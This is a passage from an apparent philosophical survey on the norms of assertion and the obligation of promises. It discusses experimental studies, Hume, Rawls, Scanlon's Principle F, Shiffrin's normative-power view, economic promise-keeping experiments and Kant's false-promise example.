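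Strangely, 60 per cent of people said that Bob knew something false. Turri's explanation is that the plain wording leads some people to answer from Bob's point of view. If so, they may read "should" in the same way, in which case the experiments mainly show that the word has two readings, one about what the facts call for and one about what makes sense given Bob's evidence. That is close to DeRose's distinction. Even with Turri's correction, more people said that Bob should speak than that he knew, whichever wording they saw. Turri can accept this because his version of the rule allows exceptions, as does the rule that people should give to charity. But *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, a later defence of the knowledge rule, puts it "far beyond reasonable doubt", which is hard to reconcile with answers that shift by 70 points when the options change.

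*Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan* (Kneer, 2021) is the largest comparison between countries, with 1,091 participants in two studies. One study reused the case of Bob and the car. When participants were told that Bob's belief was reasonable but false, 80 per cent of the Americans, 75 per cent of the Germans and 83 per cent of the Japanese said that he should state it. Turri's point about wording may apply here too, because participants could answer only yes or no.

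The other study is harder to explain away. In its scenario, a woman at an airport asks Carlos which gate the flight to Paris leaves from, and he says gate 24. When he had found the flight on the departures list, at least 96 per cent of participants in every country approved of his answer. When he had only a hunch, 12 per cent of the Americans approved, 7 per cent of the Germans and 2 per cent of the Japanese. Most participants accepted that Carlos believed what he said, so sincerity alone did not satisfy them. They also expected him to have taken some care to get it right, which is the other part of truthfulness.

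They were more forgiving about truth itself. Graham (2023), in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, argues that the rule people accept and enforce on one another requires neither knowledge nor truth. Kneer and Marsili (2025), in *The Truth about Assertion and Retraction*, interpret the experiments similarly and suggest that an assertion must be true to be successful, but not to be permissible. This is roughly Dummett's starting point, where someone who asserts something false is like a player who has lost a game without cheating.

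### What a speaker takes on by asserting

The norms so far concern the position a speaker should be in before she asserts something, while other accounts begin with what she owes afterwards. The American pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce compared asserting something to swearing to it before a notary, which makes the speaker liable if it turns out to be false. He thought ordinary assertion has milder penalties of the same kind.

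Robert Brandom developed this idea in *Making It Explicit* (1994). On his account, a speaker who asserts something commits herself to giving reasons for it if challenged, and allows others to repeat it on her authority. Suppose the visitor passes the stranger's directions on to his wife, and she asks how he knows. He can answer that a woman outside the bakery told him. If the stranger is asked the same question, she cannot refer it to someone else so easily, and has to give a reason, such as that she walks to the station every morning, or take her directions back.

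Michael Rescorla denies that there is any norm for making assertions. He thinks norms apply only after a challenge, when the speaker must defend her claim or retract it. John MacFarlane keeps a truth norm and adds a duty to retract any assertion that turns out to be untrue. He also thinks that the truth of some statements depends on the standpoint of the person judging them, but Kneer and Marsili find that people do not require speakers to retract a statement just because it counts as false from a later standpoint.

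Commitment lets a listener make demands of a speaker, not just predictions about her. Before the stranger spoke, the visitor could predict that a local would know the way, but nobody owed him an explanation if he was wrong. Once she has said "left at the church", he can hold her to it, even if he suspected all along that she was guessing. But a commitment to defend a claim is not quite a commitment to be truthful, because a liar with a good enough story can answer every challenge and never have to retract. Accounts like Rescorla's explain why the stranger is answerable for what she says, but not why it would be wrong of her to say something she believes is false.

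Accounts based on assurance come closer to this. In "Getting Told and Being Believed" (2005), Richard Moran contrasts telling with leaving evidence. A dripping umbrella in the hall is a reason to think it is raining, whatever its owner intended. If she tells a guest that it is raining, she offers her word as a reason to believe it and takes responsibility for that reason being good. Edward Hinchman's "Telling as Inviting to Trust" (2005) describes telling as an invitation that the hearer can accept or decline. This would explain why people can feel insulted when others don't believe them, which Elizabeth Anscombe had noticed earlier.

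A cyclist who overhears the directions and follows them also ends up at the canal. He had as much evidence as the visitor that the station was on the left, but he can hardly accuse the stranger of betraying his trust, because she was not talking to him. The visitor can, because she invited him to trust her. However, as critics such as Lackey have stressed, an assurance does not make a statement any more likely to be true, and the stranger may be hopeless at directions. The normative expectation gives the visitor a claim against her, but he still needs a predictive one before it is sensible to turn left.

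### How much lying can a constitutive rule survive?

People can break a rule that defines an activity and still be doing that activity. Otherwise nobody could cheat at cards or tell a lie. This can be true even when they break the rule very often. For years, football referees seldom penalised goalkeepers who held the ball longer than the six seconds the laws allowed, and nobody thought the teams had stopped playing football. But if one player starts moving pawns diagonally like bishops and the other doesn't object, it becomes doubtful that they are playing chess.

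This suggests that whether people are making assertions depends on how they respond to breaches, not on how many there are. Suppose that nine directions in ten are false in some town, but that people there still hide their lies, make excuses when caught, and get angry when others lie to them. On Williamson's view, they are still making assertions, though very bad ones. They have lost the predictive expectation of truthfulness but kept the normative one. In another town, people give equally bad directions and nobody minds, not even the person who has followed them to the canal. Williamson's rule seems not to be in force there, and if it isn't, nobody in the town is asserting anything, although they use the same sentences as everyone else.

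Some philosophers doubt this. Ball, in *Response to Hindriks and Kooii*, describes Frank Hindriks's view that assertion is fundamentally the expression of belief, and that the knowledge norm applies only where people require sincerity. On that view, people in the second town could still make assertions but would have no norm for them.

Peter Pagin asks what could put a norm of assertion in force. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* explains his objection, the rules of chess apply because people have decided to play chess, and players can settle a dispute by looking in the rule book. No one decides to play assertion. Philosophers have also argued about its rule for decades while still understanding one another's assertions, which would be odd if understanding an assertion meant grasping the rule. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp reply that philosophers disagree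 only about the general principle and agree about particular cases. But philosophers seem to disagree about the cat owner and the lottery, or at least about what those cases prove.

Turri's answer to Pagin's question is that people keep the rule in force by policing it. Animals learn to ignore those that raise false alarms too often, so any lasting system of signals needs something to limit dishonesty. Among humans, this is partly the criticism that speakers face when they assert what they do not know. Turri's account is plausible, but it makes the norm look less like the rules of chess. If people police the rule because the practice would otherwise decay, that supports the causal version of the dependence claim, and the rule could limit dishonesty without being part of the definition of assertion.

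### Lies that nobody believes

When the bank robber denies the robbery in front of people who all know he did it, he has, on Williamson's view, asserted something and broken the rule. On a commitment account, he has committed himself to defending his denial, and he goes on to defend it. The case is harder for an assurance account, because he isn't inviting anybody to trust him. Defenders of that account can say that he asserts his innocence without *telling* anyone about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Assertion*, Elizabeth Fricker is likewise concerned mainly with tellings, which are assertions that aim to let a hearer know something.

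Those who think that every lie aims to deceive have argued either that the robber is not asserting anything or that he does mean to deceive somebody in some way. Krstić (2021) designed a case to block both replies. Pinocchio, whose nose grows when he lies, wants the police to find out the truth, so he tells them something false and lets them watch his nose. He intends them to work out the truth from the false statement and the growing nose. He is informing them rather than trying to deceive them, and his method works only because he is lying.

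If these are assertions, then a speaker can assert something without intending any hearer to believe it, and only the normative expectation remains.

### Is there a single act for the norm to define?

Herman Cappelen, in "Against Assertion" (2011), argues that philosophers are wrong to look for the norm of assertion, because "assertion" doesn't pick out any act that people perform. He thinks that people say things and are held to standards for doing so, but that the standards change with the situation. For example, a host serving a curry from the freezer may be fairly sure that he made it for a vegan dinner. He can tell a guest who mildly dislikes cheese, "There's no cheese in this," but he should check first if cheese could kill her. Cappelen concludes that nobody needs the category of assertion to explain how people talk.

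Some responses to the curry example are less drastic. Sanford Goldberg proposes a single norm whose demands vary with what speaker and hearer can reasonably take each other to need. Turri has suggested that people perform different acts, from conjecturing through asserting to guaranteeing, each with its own fixed standard. McKenna, in *Assertion, Complexity and Sincerity*, argues that those drawn to the knowledge norm should define assertion by a system of rules.

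Cappelen seems right about the evidence a speaker needs. The host should be just as careful if he hands his allergic guest the plate without a word, so the higher standard comes from the danger and has little to do with asserting. If the curry contains cheese, he has been careless whether or not he spoke, but if he told her there was none, she can also say, "You told me it was safe." It is more plausible that asserting makes a speaker answerable in this way than that it requires an exact amount of evidence, and the commitment and assurance accounts try to describe this answerability.

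### What happens when the truth is costly?

If speaking does make people answerable, it should give them a reason to be truthful even when they would gain by lying. Amadae presents this as the main difference between Lewis and Searle. Lewis and the game theorists who followed him hold that truthfulness comes from aligned interests, while Searle thinks that speaking itself creates a reason to be truthful. A woman who says "It is raining" and means it intends to make certain sounds, and also intends those sounds to be true only if it is raining. She has thereby accepted that whether she has spoken correctly depends on the weather, so she cannot treat the truth of what she says as no concern of hers. Searle calls such a reason desire-independent because she has it whatever she wants.

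Amadae gives the example of a man and a woman who share a basement office with no view of the weather. The man wants the woman's umbrella. On a wet day, he gains by telling her that it is dry, so that she leaves the umbrella behind. On a game theorist's account, he will lie if the umbrella is all he cares about, and she will ignore his weather reports if she knows what he wants. Searle's account implies that the man has a reason to tell her the truth even while he wants the umbrella. He may well ignore that reason, but if he does, she has a legitimate complaint against him.

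The two accounts also differ over whether words keep their meaning when a speaker stops being truthful. In an example from Joseph Heath, a builder calls out "block" or "slab" and his assistant fetches it. They understand each other perfectly while both want to finish the job. Then the builder learns that he is paid by the hour, while the assistant is still paid by the job. The builder now has a motive to waste time by calling for the wrong thing, and Heath concludes that all his speech "suddenly becomes meaningless". That goes too far, because an assistant who brings a slab when the wall needs a block has understood the word "slab", and the trick depends on his understanding it. He just can't rely on the calls any more to learn what the wall needs. Searle can say this more easily, since on his view the builder is misusing words that keep their meaning.

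Lewis recognized that interests can conflict, since people might like everyone else to be truthful while lying themselves. He relied on people being "habitually truthful" and on others being used to it. Amadae objects that this assumes the very habit he needed to explain. But the habit seems real, given how much money people passed up by not lying in the die-rolling experiments. A theory that counts only money would not predict this restraint, and Searle's view fits it better. However, an economist can add a dislike of lying to people's preferences, as Kartik did, and then predict the same restraint without mentioning reasons that come from speech. The experiments do not show which description is right. Searle's account also does not predict how many people will act on the reason they have.

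## Does a promise bind because people expect promises to be kept?

Searle holds that a speaker who asserts something gives herself a reason to be truthful, whatever else she wants. A promise seems to create a reason even more directly. If a stranger promises to wait for a visitor, she owes him part of her afternoon just because she said she would wait. Most explanations of this obligation appeal to an expectation, either the general one that people keep their promises or the particular one she has raised in the visitor. Other philosophers think her promise would bind her even if nobody expected her to keep it.

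### Hume's two farmers

In *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume found nothing in the mind of a person who promises that could create an obligation. A resolution couldn't, because people may change their minds about what they have resolved to do. A desire to perform couldn't either, because people promise to do things they openly dislike. Nor could willing the act itself, since Hume thought that the will affects only present actions and a promise concerns the future. The last possibility was willing the obligation. But on his view, people have an obligation to do something when neglecting it would displease them in a particular way, and they can't change such feelings by deciding to. He compared the supposed power of a promise to transubstantiation, in which a priest's words and intention are enough to turn bread into something else.

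Hume also argued that every natural duty has a natural motive behind it. A father ought to look after his children, and he is also inclined to. But in Hume's view, nobody has any inclination to keep a promise apart from the thought that one ought to. He concluded that people invented promising because they needed it.

He illustrated the need with two farmers. One has corn that is ripe today, and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain by working together on both days. But they don't care about each other, and the neighbour knows that if he helps today, he can't rely on gratitude to bring him help tomorrow. So each works alone, and both lose their harvests.

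Suppose a day's help saves a farmer five sacks of corn and takes effort that the helper values at two sacks. If two farmers help each other, each gains three sacks. But once the farmer whose corn ripens first has been helped, he is two sacks better off staying at home the next day than returning the help. His neighbour can foresee this, so he doesn't help in the first place.

Hume's solution is a special form of words. By saying "I promise", the farmer with the early corn exposes himself to "the penalty of never being trusted again" if he stays at home. Breaking his word would save him two this year but lose him three at every later harvest. If he values each harvest at δ times the one before, as the stallholder valued his rounds with a regular customer, he does at least as well by keeping his word when 3δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, which means δ ≥ 2/5.

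In this arrangement, the neighbour helps because he expects the farmer to keep his promise, and the farmer keeps it so that his neighbour will expect him to keep future ones. Hume called self-interest the first obligation to keep promises. A moral feeling comes later, through education, political persuasion and a regard for the public interest. A farmer who is about to sell his land and move away badly needs that feeling, since breaking his promise would no longer put his future harvests at risk.

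Hume found support in the details of the practice. A man who says "I promise" while secretly meaning not to bind himself has still promised, but a man who is obviously joking has not. Theologians held that a baptism was invalid if the priest secretly withheld his intention. Hume thought people had never adopted the same rule for promises because it would be too inconvenient. Similarly, a wounded man must pay the surgeon he promised to pay, while the victim of a robbery needn't pay the robber, though both promised out of fear. Hume took this to show that people had shaped the rules to suit the public interest. The comparison with the surgeon is less convincing than the one with the priest, because the robber caused the danger he offered to remove and the surgeon did not, which would matter whether or not anyone had invented promising.

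### Is breaking a promise like riding without a ticket?

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls offered a different reason for the departing farmer to keep his word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), Rawls thought that promises exist only within a practice, as home runs exist only within baseball. The main rule of the practice is that anyone who says "I promise to do X" in the right circumstances must do X, unless a recognized excuse applies.

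A rule does not create a moral duty merely by existing, since a gang can have rules too. Rawls therefore added a principle of fairness, which requires people to do their part in an institution if it is just and they have voluntarily accepted its benefits. The farmer got help with his corn because his neighbour trusted promises, and people maintain that trust by keeping their promises. If he now stays at home, he is like a passenger who rides a tram without a ticket while other people's fares keep it running. His act is unfair even if the practice survives it and he never needs anybody's trust again.

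On this view, promise-breakers exploit a shared good, the community's general expectation that promises will be kept. But this seems to misidentify who can complain when a promise is broken. *Promises, Practices, and Reciprocity* compares two promises to take a woman to the shops, one made to her and the other to her sister. If the promisor stays at home, he takes the same unfair advantage of the practice in both cases, yet he wrongs whichever of them he made the promise to.

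Some defenders of the practice view accept this result. Murphy (2025), in *If You Do Have the Power to Promise, We'll Grant you All*, takes Hume's side and concedes that such a view must deny that a promisor owes performance to the promisee in particular. *Promises, Practices, and Reciprocity* tries to avoid the concession. It argues that people who take part in a practice contribute to it as well as benefit from it, and that their contribution gives them a claim to whatever benefits its rules assign them. The rules of promising assign performance to the promisee, so the sister can claim it but a passer-by cannot. This seems a good answer where the sister has kept promises of her own. It is harder to apply to a three-year-old, who has contributed nothing yet but can still complain when her father forgets his promise to take her to the zoo.

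Another objection concerns the first promises anyone made. Van Roojen, in *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*, points out that nobody can free-ride on a practice that doesn't exist yet. If the duty to keep promises comes from the practice, the people who started it had no such duty, and must have kept their promises because they mistakenly believed they had one. This is a fair objection to Rawls, but Hume has an answer. His farmers can begin exchanging help because each foresees that the other will stop helping if he does, and nobody has to feel any duty until the habit is well established.

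### Scanlon's two strangers

Scanlon thinks that philosophers who start from a social practice of promising misidentify what is wrong with breaking a promise. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he imagines a hunter in a strange land whose spear has landed across a river. A stranger's boomerang lands near the hunter, and the stranger appears on the opposite bank and picks up the spear. The two men share no practice of making agreements. The hunter gets the stranger to believe that he will return the boomerang if the stranger returns the spear. The stranger throws the spear across, and the hunter picks it up and walks off into the woods without returning the boomerang.

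Most people would agree that the hunter has wronged the stranger, and the wrong doesn't seem to depend on any rule of promising. But if he never meant to return the boomerang, he has deceived the stranger, and a duty not to deceive people is enough to condemn him. To show that he also had a duty to do what he led the stranger to expect, Scanlon needs a hunter who meant to return the boomerang and changed his mind once he had the spear. That hunter seems to have done wrong too, though perhaps a little less obviously.

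Scanlon explains it by a principle that he calls Principle F, for fidelity. Suppose Ruth has helped Tom with his corn, and he has told her that he will help with hers tomorrow. The principle has six conditions:

1. Tom freely and deliberately leads Ruth to expect that he will come, unless she agrees that he needn't.
2. He knows that she wants to be sure of this.
3. He is trying to make her sure, and has good reason to think he has succeeded.
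4. Ruth knows that he has these beliefs and intentions.
5. Tom means her to know this, and knows that she does.
6. Ruth knows that he has this further knowledge and intention.

If all six hold, Tom must come, unless he has some special justification or Ruth lets him off.

The first and third conditions exclude expectations that people create by accident. A baker who opens at seven every morning doesn't owe it to a neighbour to keep doing so because she has begun to set her watch by him. The second excludes most threats, since the person threatened seldom wants to be sure that the threatener will carry them out. The last three ensure that Tom and Ruth each understand what the other is doing, so that neither can later claim to have misunderstood. None of the six conditions mentions promising. On Scanlon's view, saying "I promise" is one efficient way to meet them, and "I'll be there, trust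 me" can do just as well.

Scanlon defends the principle by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject it. Thomsen (2011), in *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises*, illustrates the case for it with a mother who asks her son to promise to look after his younger brother abroad. She wants to stop worrying, but mainly she wants the younger boy to be looked after. People have strong reasons to want assurances of this kind, and the principle burdens speakers very little, since a speaker who doesn't want to commit himself need only add that he may change his mind.

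Ruth also doesn't have to lose anything by believing him. Scanlon describes a man called Harold, whose friend has promised not to tell his new colleagues about an embarrassing incident in his past. The promise doesn't change anything Harold does, but she would still wrong him by telling them. This counts against the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's view, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires that the promisee actually lose something by relying on the promise.

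### Why should Ruth believe Tom?

Suppose Tom would rather go fishing, and has no reason to help Ruth tomorrow apart from his promise. Ruth would naturally expect him to come because he has promised and so has a duty to come. But under Scanlon's Principle F, he has that duty only if she already expects him.

Wallace and Kolodny (2003), in *Promises and Practices Revisited*, press this objection against Scanlon. In the four steps that van Roojen quotes from them, applied here to Tom and Ruth, it runs as follows:

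1. For Tom's duty under Principle F to assure Ruth that he will come, he must first have that duty.
2. For him to have it, the first condition of the principle must hold.
3. For that condition to hold, Ruth must first be assured that he will come.
4. So his duty can assure her only if something else has assured her already.

Hodgson's act-utilitarians faced a similar circle, since a promise between them added nothing unless somebody already relied on it. H. A. Prichard found a related difficulty in the 1940s. He concluded that people can make promises only if something like an agreement to keep agreements already exists between them. It can't be an ordinary agreement, because it would then depend on another one. Scanlon replied directly to Elizabeth Anscombe's version of the objection.

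Scanlon replies that it is wrong, independently of Principle F, to lead somebody to rely on a false belief about what one intends to do. If Ruth thinks Tom takes this wrong seriously, she has reason to believe that he intends to come, since otherwise he wouldn't have told her so. People usually do what they firmly intend, so she can expect him to come. Once she expects him, Principle F applies, and he has a duty not to change his mind.

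Critics answer that this is the wrong kind of assurance. Tom can be sincere tonight and still wake up to good fishing weather, and Ruth asked for a promise to protect herself against that. Suppose people who sincerely say they'll help turn up 70 per cent of the time if they feel no duty to, and 95 per cent of the time if they do. Tom has a duty only if Ruth counts on him, so she can be 95 per cent confident in him if she does, but should be only 70 per cent confident if she doesn't. Either attitude is reasonable once she has it. Scanlon's reply therefore works if 70 per cent is enough for Ruth to begin counting on Tom, but not if she needs to be 90 per cent sure before she will leave her corn until tomorrow.

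Van Roojen thinks that the circle is harmless. Principle F doesn't require Ruth's expectation to come before Tom's duty, and both could begin at the same moment. The real worry is that Ruth's belief that Tom will come would be justified only if she already held it, which looks like wishful thinking. Van Roojen argues that other respectable reasoning has the same feature. Ruth's belief does differ from ordinary wishful thinking, because her confidence gives Tom a reason to turn up, whereas a gambler's confidence does nothing to help his horse win. But this shows only that she could reasonably keep an expectation she already had, not why she should form one if she is doubtful.

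In *Intention, Expectation, and Promissory Obligation*, Roth (2016) tries to remove the need for evidence that the promisor is reliable. He proposes that to accept Tom's promise to come, Ruth must intend that he come. Someone who intends to go for a walk normally believes that she will go, without first needing evidence of her own reliability. If intending something always includes believing that it will happen, Ruth can acquire the belief by accepting the promise. His proposal explains why a person who overhears a promise can believe it but can't accept it or release the promisor. The comparison with a walk is strained, though, because Tom controls whether he comes. Ruth could hardly intend that he come without some confidence that he will respect her decision.

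Wallace and Kolodny conclude that Scanlon needs the practice of promising after all, which he wanted to avoid. Tom has a duty not to exploit the practice, whatever Ruth thinks, and this duty gives her a reason to expect him to come. Her expectation then triggers Principle F, which gives him a further duty that he owes to her in particular. On this hybrid account, the practice makes it possible for a promise to assure somebody, and the assurance explains why the promisee is the one to complain. However, the account still faces van Roojen's question about how the practice began.

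Encarnacion (2014), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, defends Scanlon's theory against the charge of circularity but objects that it implies some people cannot make binding promises, although they clearly can. Encarnacion therefore proposes a modified theory meant to keep Scanlon's main insights while avoiding both that result and the risk of circularity.

### Promises to doubters and to the dying

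Encarnacion's complaint is easiest to understand where a promisee doesn't believe a promise, and promises to the dying raise a different difficulty. The accounts so far treat the two cases differently:

| Source of the duty | Promise to someone who doubts it | Secret promise to a dying man who believed it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest (Hume's first obligation) | Weak, since there is little trust left to lose | None, since nobody will find out |
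| Fairness to the practice (Rawls) | Binds | Binds |
| Assurance (Scanlon) | Does not bind | Binds, on the wording of Principle F |
| Practice and assurance (Wallace and Kolodny) | Binds, but only through the practice | Binds in both ways |

Scanlon discusses a case in which the person receiving a promise doubts it. A spendthrift asks a friend for a loan and sincerely promises to repay it. The friend has lent him money before and doesn't expect to be repaid. Scanlon accepts that Principle F gives the spendthrift no duty to repay, but suggests that he owes the money out of gratitude.

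Shiffrin (2007), in *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism*, finds this unconvincing. Gratitude doesn't normally require people to give a present back. She also imagines a lender who says that the money is part of a deal, not a gift, and that he wants it back, though he wouldn't bet on getting it. His low opinion of the borrower doesn't cancel the debt. In her version of Harold's case, Harold is so anxious that he tells his friend she will surely give away his secret, but she is still bound to keep it. If promises from people with bad reputations didn't bind, such people would also have no way to show they had reformed, since they could never make another promise to keep.

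The practice view explains the borrower's case better, because he used the words of a promise and took the money. But the hybrid account no longer explains why the lender has a special complaint. Passi (2023), in *Promising by Normative Assurance*, illustrates this problem with an artist whose unreliable friend Abe promises to help install his work at an exhibition. The artist accepts without believing him. Over the following weeks Abe is punctual and helpful, so the artist starts to count on him and doesn't hire anyone else. If Abe then fails to come, he has wronged the artist, not just everybody who keeps promises, even though the artist had no expectation for Principle F to protect when Abe made the promise.

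Passi suggests that a promise offers a different assurance. Abe can make the artist believe that not coming would wrong him, even though he can't make the artist believe that he will come. The artist then has the normative expectation without the predictive one. This account fits the case very well, and it also fits a daughter who accepts her father's promise to watch her football match while privately doubting that he'll be there. It is less clear whether the account avoids the circularity. The artist needs some reason to believe that Abe would be wronging him, and the obvious reason is that Abe already has the duty that this belief was supposed to help create.

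With a deathbed promise, by contrast, the promisee believed the promise but will never know whether the promisor kept it. *Consequentialism and Promises* (Liberman 2020) describes a case from W. D. Ross in which a man promises someone who is dying that he will give the dying man's property to a particular person. That person knows nothing about the promise, and somebody else would make better use of the property. Ross thought that honest people would still see a duty to keep the promise.

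If promises bind only because breaking them disappoints people, Ross's promisor has no duty to keep his promise. Some utilitarians accept this. Jan Narveson claimed that most people wouldn't bother to keep a promise once the promisee had clearly stopped caring about it. Páll Árdal pointed out that people die happier if they know that others generally keep promises made to the dying, which gives utilitarians a reason to keep them. But as Patrick Atiyah noted, a promise that nobody else knows about can't affect what people generally believe. Alastair Norcross imagines a man who has promised his dying grandfather to return a stolen statue to an abandoned temple. On the way, he meets a merchant who wants to buy it. Norcross thinks that selling the statue might be the better act, but that a person with a proper commitment to promises would find it hard to do. This explains why people admire the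 grandson if he returns the statue, but it implies that he does the wrong thing, the conclusion Ross found incredible.

Scanlon can explain deathbed promises better than the utilitarians can. All six conditions held when the dying man heard the promise, and he can no longer release the promisor. The assurance was also valuable to him mainly because he wanted the thing done, as it was to the mother who wanted someone to look after her younger son. The dead man can't feel let down, but what he wanted can still happen or fail to happen. So Principle F seems to cover most deathbed promises, if the dying person believed them. Promises to people too confused to form an expectation remain a problem. So do promises to small children, which Nick Leonard raises as an objection to expectation theories in general, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

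### A power to give someone authority

Shiffrin thinks these difficulties come from looking for some change in the world, such as a new belief in the promisee's mind, to explain the new duty. On her view, a promise creates the duty directly. The promisor exercises a normative power, which is an ability to change what people owe one another by expressing the intention to change it. Owens defends a view of this kind and distinguishes it from expectation theories, which he says deny that promises come from such a power.

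The idea is less strange than Hume made it sound if consent works in the same way. A patient can make it permissible for a doctor to touch her simply by communicating that she agrees to an examination, and few people find that mysterious. Shiffrin argues that a person who could never give such permission would have little worthwhile control over her own body, since she could not let anyone touch it. She argues that people similarly need the power to promise, because without it they could not have decent relationships as equals.

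She asks readers to imagine two friends who tell each other the truth about their plans but can't commit themselves to anything. One badly wants to move to another city, but only if the other comes too. The other currently intends to come, but has attractive alternatives and may well change his mind. The keener friend is in a weak position. She might give up the idea to protect herself, offer him favours to keep him interested, or go on arguing for the move until both of them are tired of it. If he promises to come, he gives up his right to decide purely on the merits of the move, and she no longer has to persuade him.

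Hume's farmers care nothing for each other and need promises as a substitute for affection, while the friends in Shiffrin's example already like and trust each other. Her view therefore better explains promising in families, where children learn to promise and keep careful track of what their parents have promised them. She also seems right that a promise can improve a relationship even when both people would have done the same thing without it.

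David Owens thinks the power to promise is valuable because of the authority it gives the person who receives the promise. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he gives the example of a passenger who is promised a lift home and so gains the right to require the driver to take her. Owens claims that people often want this authority for its own sake, and not just because it helps them predict what others will do or make plans. The sceptical lender is not a problem for this account, because he can have authority over the borrower's repayment without expecting the borrower to respect it. Promises to the dying are harder for it to explain. James Taylor objects that a dead man can't exercise authority over anyone, so it is unclear what authority he still has.

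Theories of this kind still give conventions a role. Shiffrin accepts that custom settles which words and gestures count as promising, and when silence does. But she denies that the duty to keep a promise derives from some other duty, such as fairness to people who maintain a useful practice. She also denies that people could have managed perfectly well morally if they had never developed the practice. An opponent might say that she has shown only that people have a duty to create a practice of promising. She resists this, but adds that such an opponent would already have conceded most of what she wants, because the practice would no longer be a mere convenience.

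Murphy argues that needing a power does not mean we have it. His main target is Joseph Raz, who held that promises bind because it is desirable for people to be able to bind themselves. Murphy compares this with the powers that come from rules. A university dean can suspend students only if the regulations allow it, even if it would be much better for her to have that power. He objects that Raz reasons as if a wise legislator had already enacted every moral rule that would be good to have. By the same argument, governments would have the power to create moral duties for their citizens whenever that power would be useful.

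This is a strong objection to Raz. It is weaker against Shiffrin, who starts from decent relationships that people actually have and argues that they would be impossible without the power to promise. A follower of Hume could answer that people have such relationships because nearly every society has a practice of promising. Evidence to settle this would be hard to find, because it would require a society with friendships but no way of making commitments.

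The power can also depend on conventions. H. L. A. Hart described promising as the use of a power that accepted rules confer, much as the law lets people make wills. *A Practical Theory of Promising* (2016) similarly holds that a promisor transfers a right to a future action, and that the transfer relies on a social norm. On such a view, Tom gives Ruth a right to his help by saying certain words, which have this effect because the people around them treat the words as having it. Tom still owes the duty to Ruth, whatever she predicts, but the duty exists only if other people hold promisors to their word. The community then holds the normative expectation, and Ruth can appeal to it even if she privately thinks Tom will go fishing.

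### Why do people actually keep their promises?

Experiments can show whether people who keep promises are responding to the other person's expectation or to having given their word, though they can't show where the duty to keep a promise comes from. In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg tested the effect of promises using a game between two anonymous players. The first player could stay out, in which case both received $5, or could trust the second. If she trusted him, he could keep $14 and leave her with nothing, or he could take $10 and roll a die that gave her $12 on five of its six faces. An unlucky roll also left her with nothing, so if she got nothing, she couldn't be sure whether he had been selfish.

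In one version, the second player could send the first a written message before they chose. Many of these messages were promises to roll, which cost nothing to make and which nobody could enforce. Without messages, 56 per cent of first players trusted their partners and 44 per cent of second players chose to roll. With messages, 74 per cent trusted and 67 per cent rolled. A first player who trusted her partner received $10 on average if he rolled, so trusting was worth more than the safe $5 only if more than half of second players rolled. The messages made trusting worthwhile by raising its expected return from $4.40 to $6.70.

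Charness and Dufwenberg attributed this to guilt. A player who thinks his partner expects him to roll feels bad about disappointing her, and promising to roll leads him to think she expects it. Players who rolled tended to believe that their partners expected more of them. But they could have decided to roll first and then assumed that others would expect it of them.

Christoph Vanberg separated the two motives in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008). Pairs of players exchanged messages before they knew which of them would make a decision much like the second player's. Vanberg then gave half of the players new partners. Only the players who had to decide learned of the switch, and they could read the messages their new partners had received earlier. So a player might face someone who expected to benefit from another player's promise. If he cared only about not disappointing her, he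 should have treated that promise like his own. About 73 per cent of players who had made a promise rolled for the partner they had promised, but only about 54 per cent rolled for a new partner who had received a promise from someone else. The players thought that both kinds of partner expected about the same from them.

This suggests that people care about keeping their word and not just about what others expect. But expectations could still matter once someone has given his word. Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer tested this in *Promises and Expectations* (2017). They used a chance device that could prevent a player from keeping his promise, and varied how reliable it was. A partner who knew that the device was unreliable had less reason to count on the promise, even if she trusted the player completely. Players who were able to keep their promises were more likely to do so when their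 partners had more reason to count on them. Because chance had set these expectations, the result can't be explained simply by players assuming that their partners expected what they already planned to do.

Dorothee Mischkowski, Rebecca Stone and Stremitzer later looked for both motives in one study, *Promises, Expectations, and Social Cooperation* (2019), which asked people to respond to short stories. People felt bound by a promise even when the promisee didn't expect them to keep it. They also disliked disappointing expectations that no promise had produced, and disliked it more when a promise had produced them. Answers about stories are weaker evidence than choices about money, but these fit the results of both earlier experiments. They also suggest that the friend who lends money without expecting it back is less likely to be repaid than one who counts on it, even if the borrower owes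 them the same.

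## Is lying wrong because it damages or exploits the practice?

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant described a man who needs money and promises to repay a loan, knowing that he never can. Kant thought this was wrong because of what would follow if everyone in need did the same. Other philosophers argue that lying is wrong because it weakens trust, or because liars take unfair advantage of the people who maintain trust by telling the truth.

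### What if everyone in need promised falsely?

Kant's Formula of Universal Law tests a person's maxim, the principle he acts on, which includes his purpose. People may act on a maxim only if they could at the same time will that it become a law for everyone. The borrower's maxim is to get money when he needs it by making a promise he won't keep. Kant argued that the borrower can't will that this become a universal law, because if everyone in need made such promises, nobody would believe them, and people "would only laugh at any such assertion as vain pretense".

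In *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, Korsgaard (1985) distinguishes senses in which the borrower might be contradicting himself. On the logical reading, he is trying to imagine something impossible. If people in need always broke their promises to repay, lenders would stop accepting such promises and the practice would die out, so he would have to make a promise that no one could make. On the practical reading, which Korsgaard defends, he wills the failure of his own plan, because he plans to get money by promising but also wills a world in which promising doesn't get anyone money.

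Hegel objected to a similar example, in which a man keeps a deposit that someone left with him, because he saw nothing contradictory about a world without deposits. Korsgaard answers that the contradiction lies in the man's plans, since he intends to use a practice while willing a world without it. This answer is harder to give on a third reading, on which the man defeats the natural purpose of promising. That purpose is supposed to be creating trust, and he may not care whether promising creates any.

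Korsgaard also prefers the practical reading because the logical one works only for acts that depend on a practice. Even if everyone murdered their rivals for jobs, killing would still be possible, but it would be a poor way to secure a job because the killer could be murdered for it in turn. The practical reading suits lying too. The bank robber made an assertion that nobody believed, so people might still make assertions in a world where everyone lied, but they couldn't deceive anybody with them.

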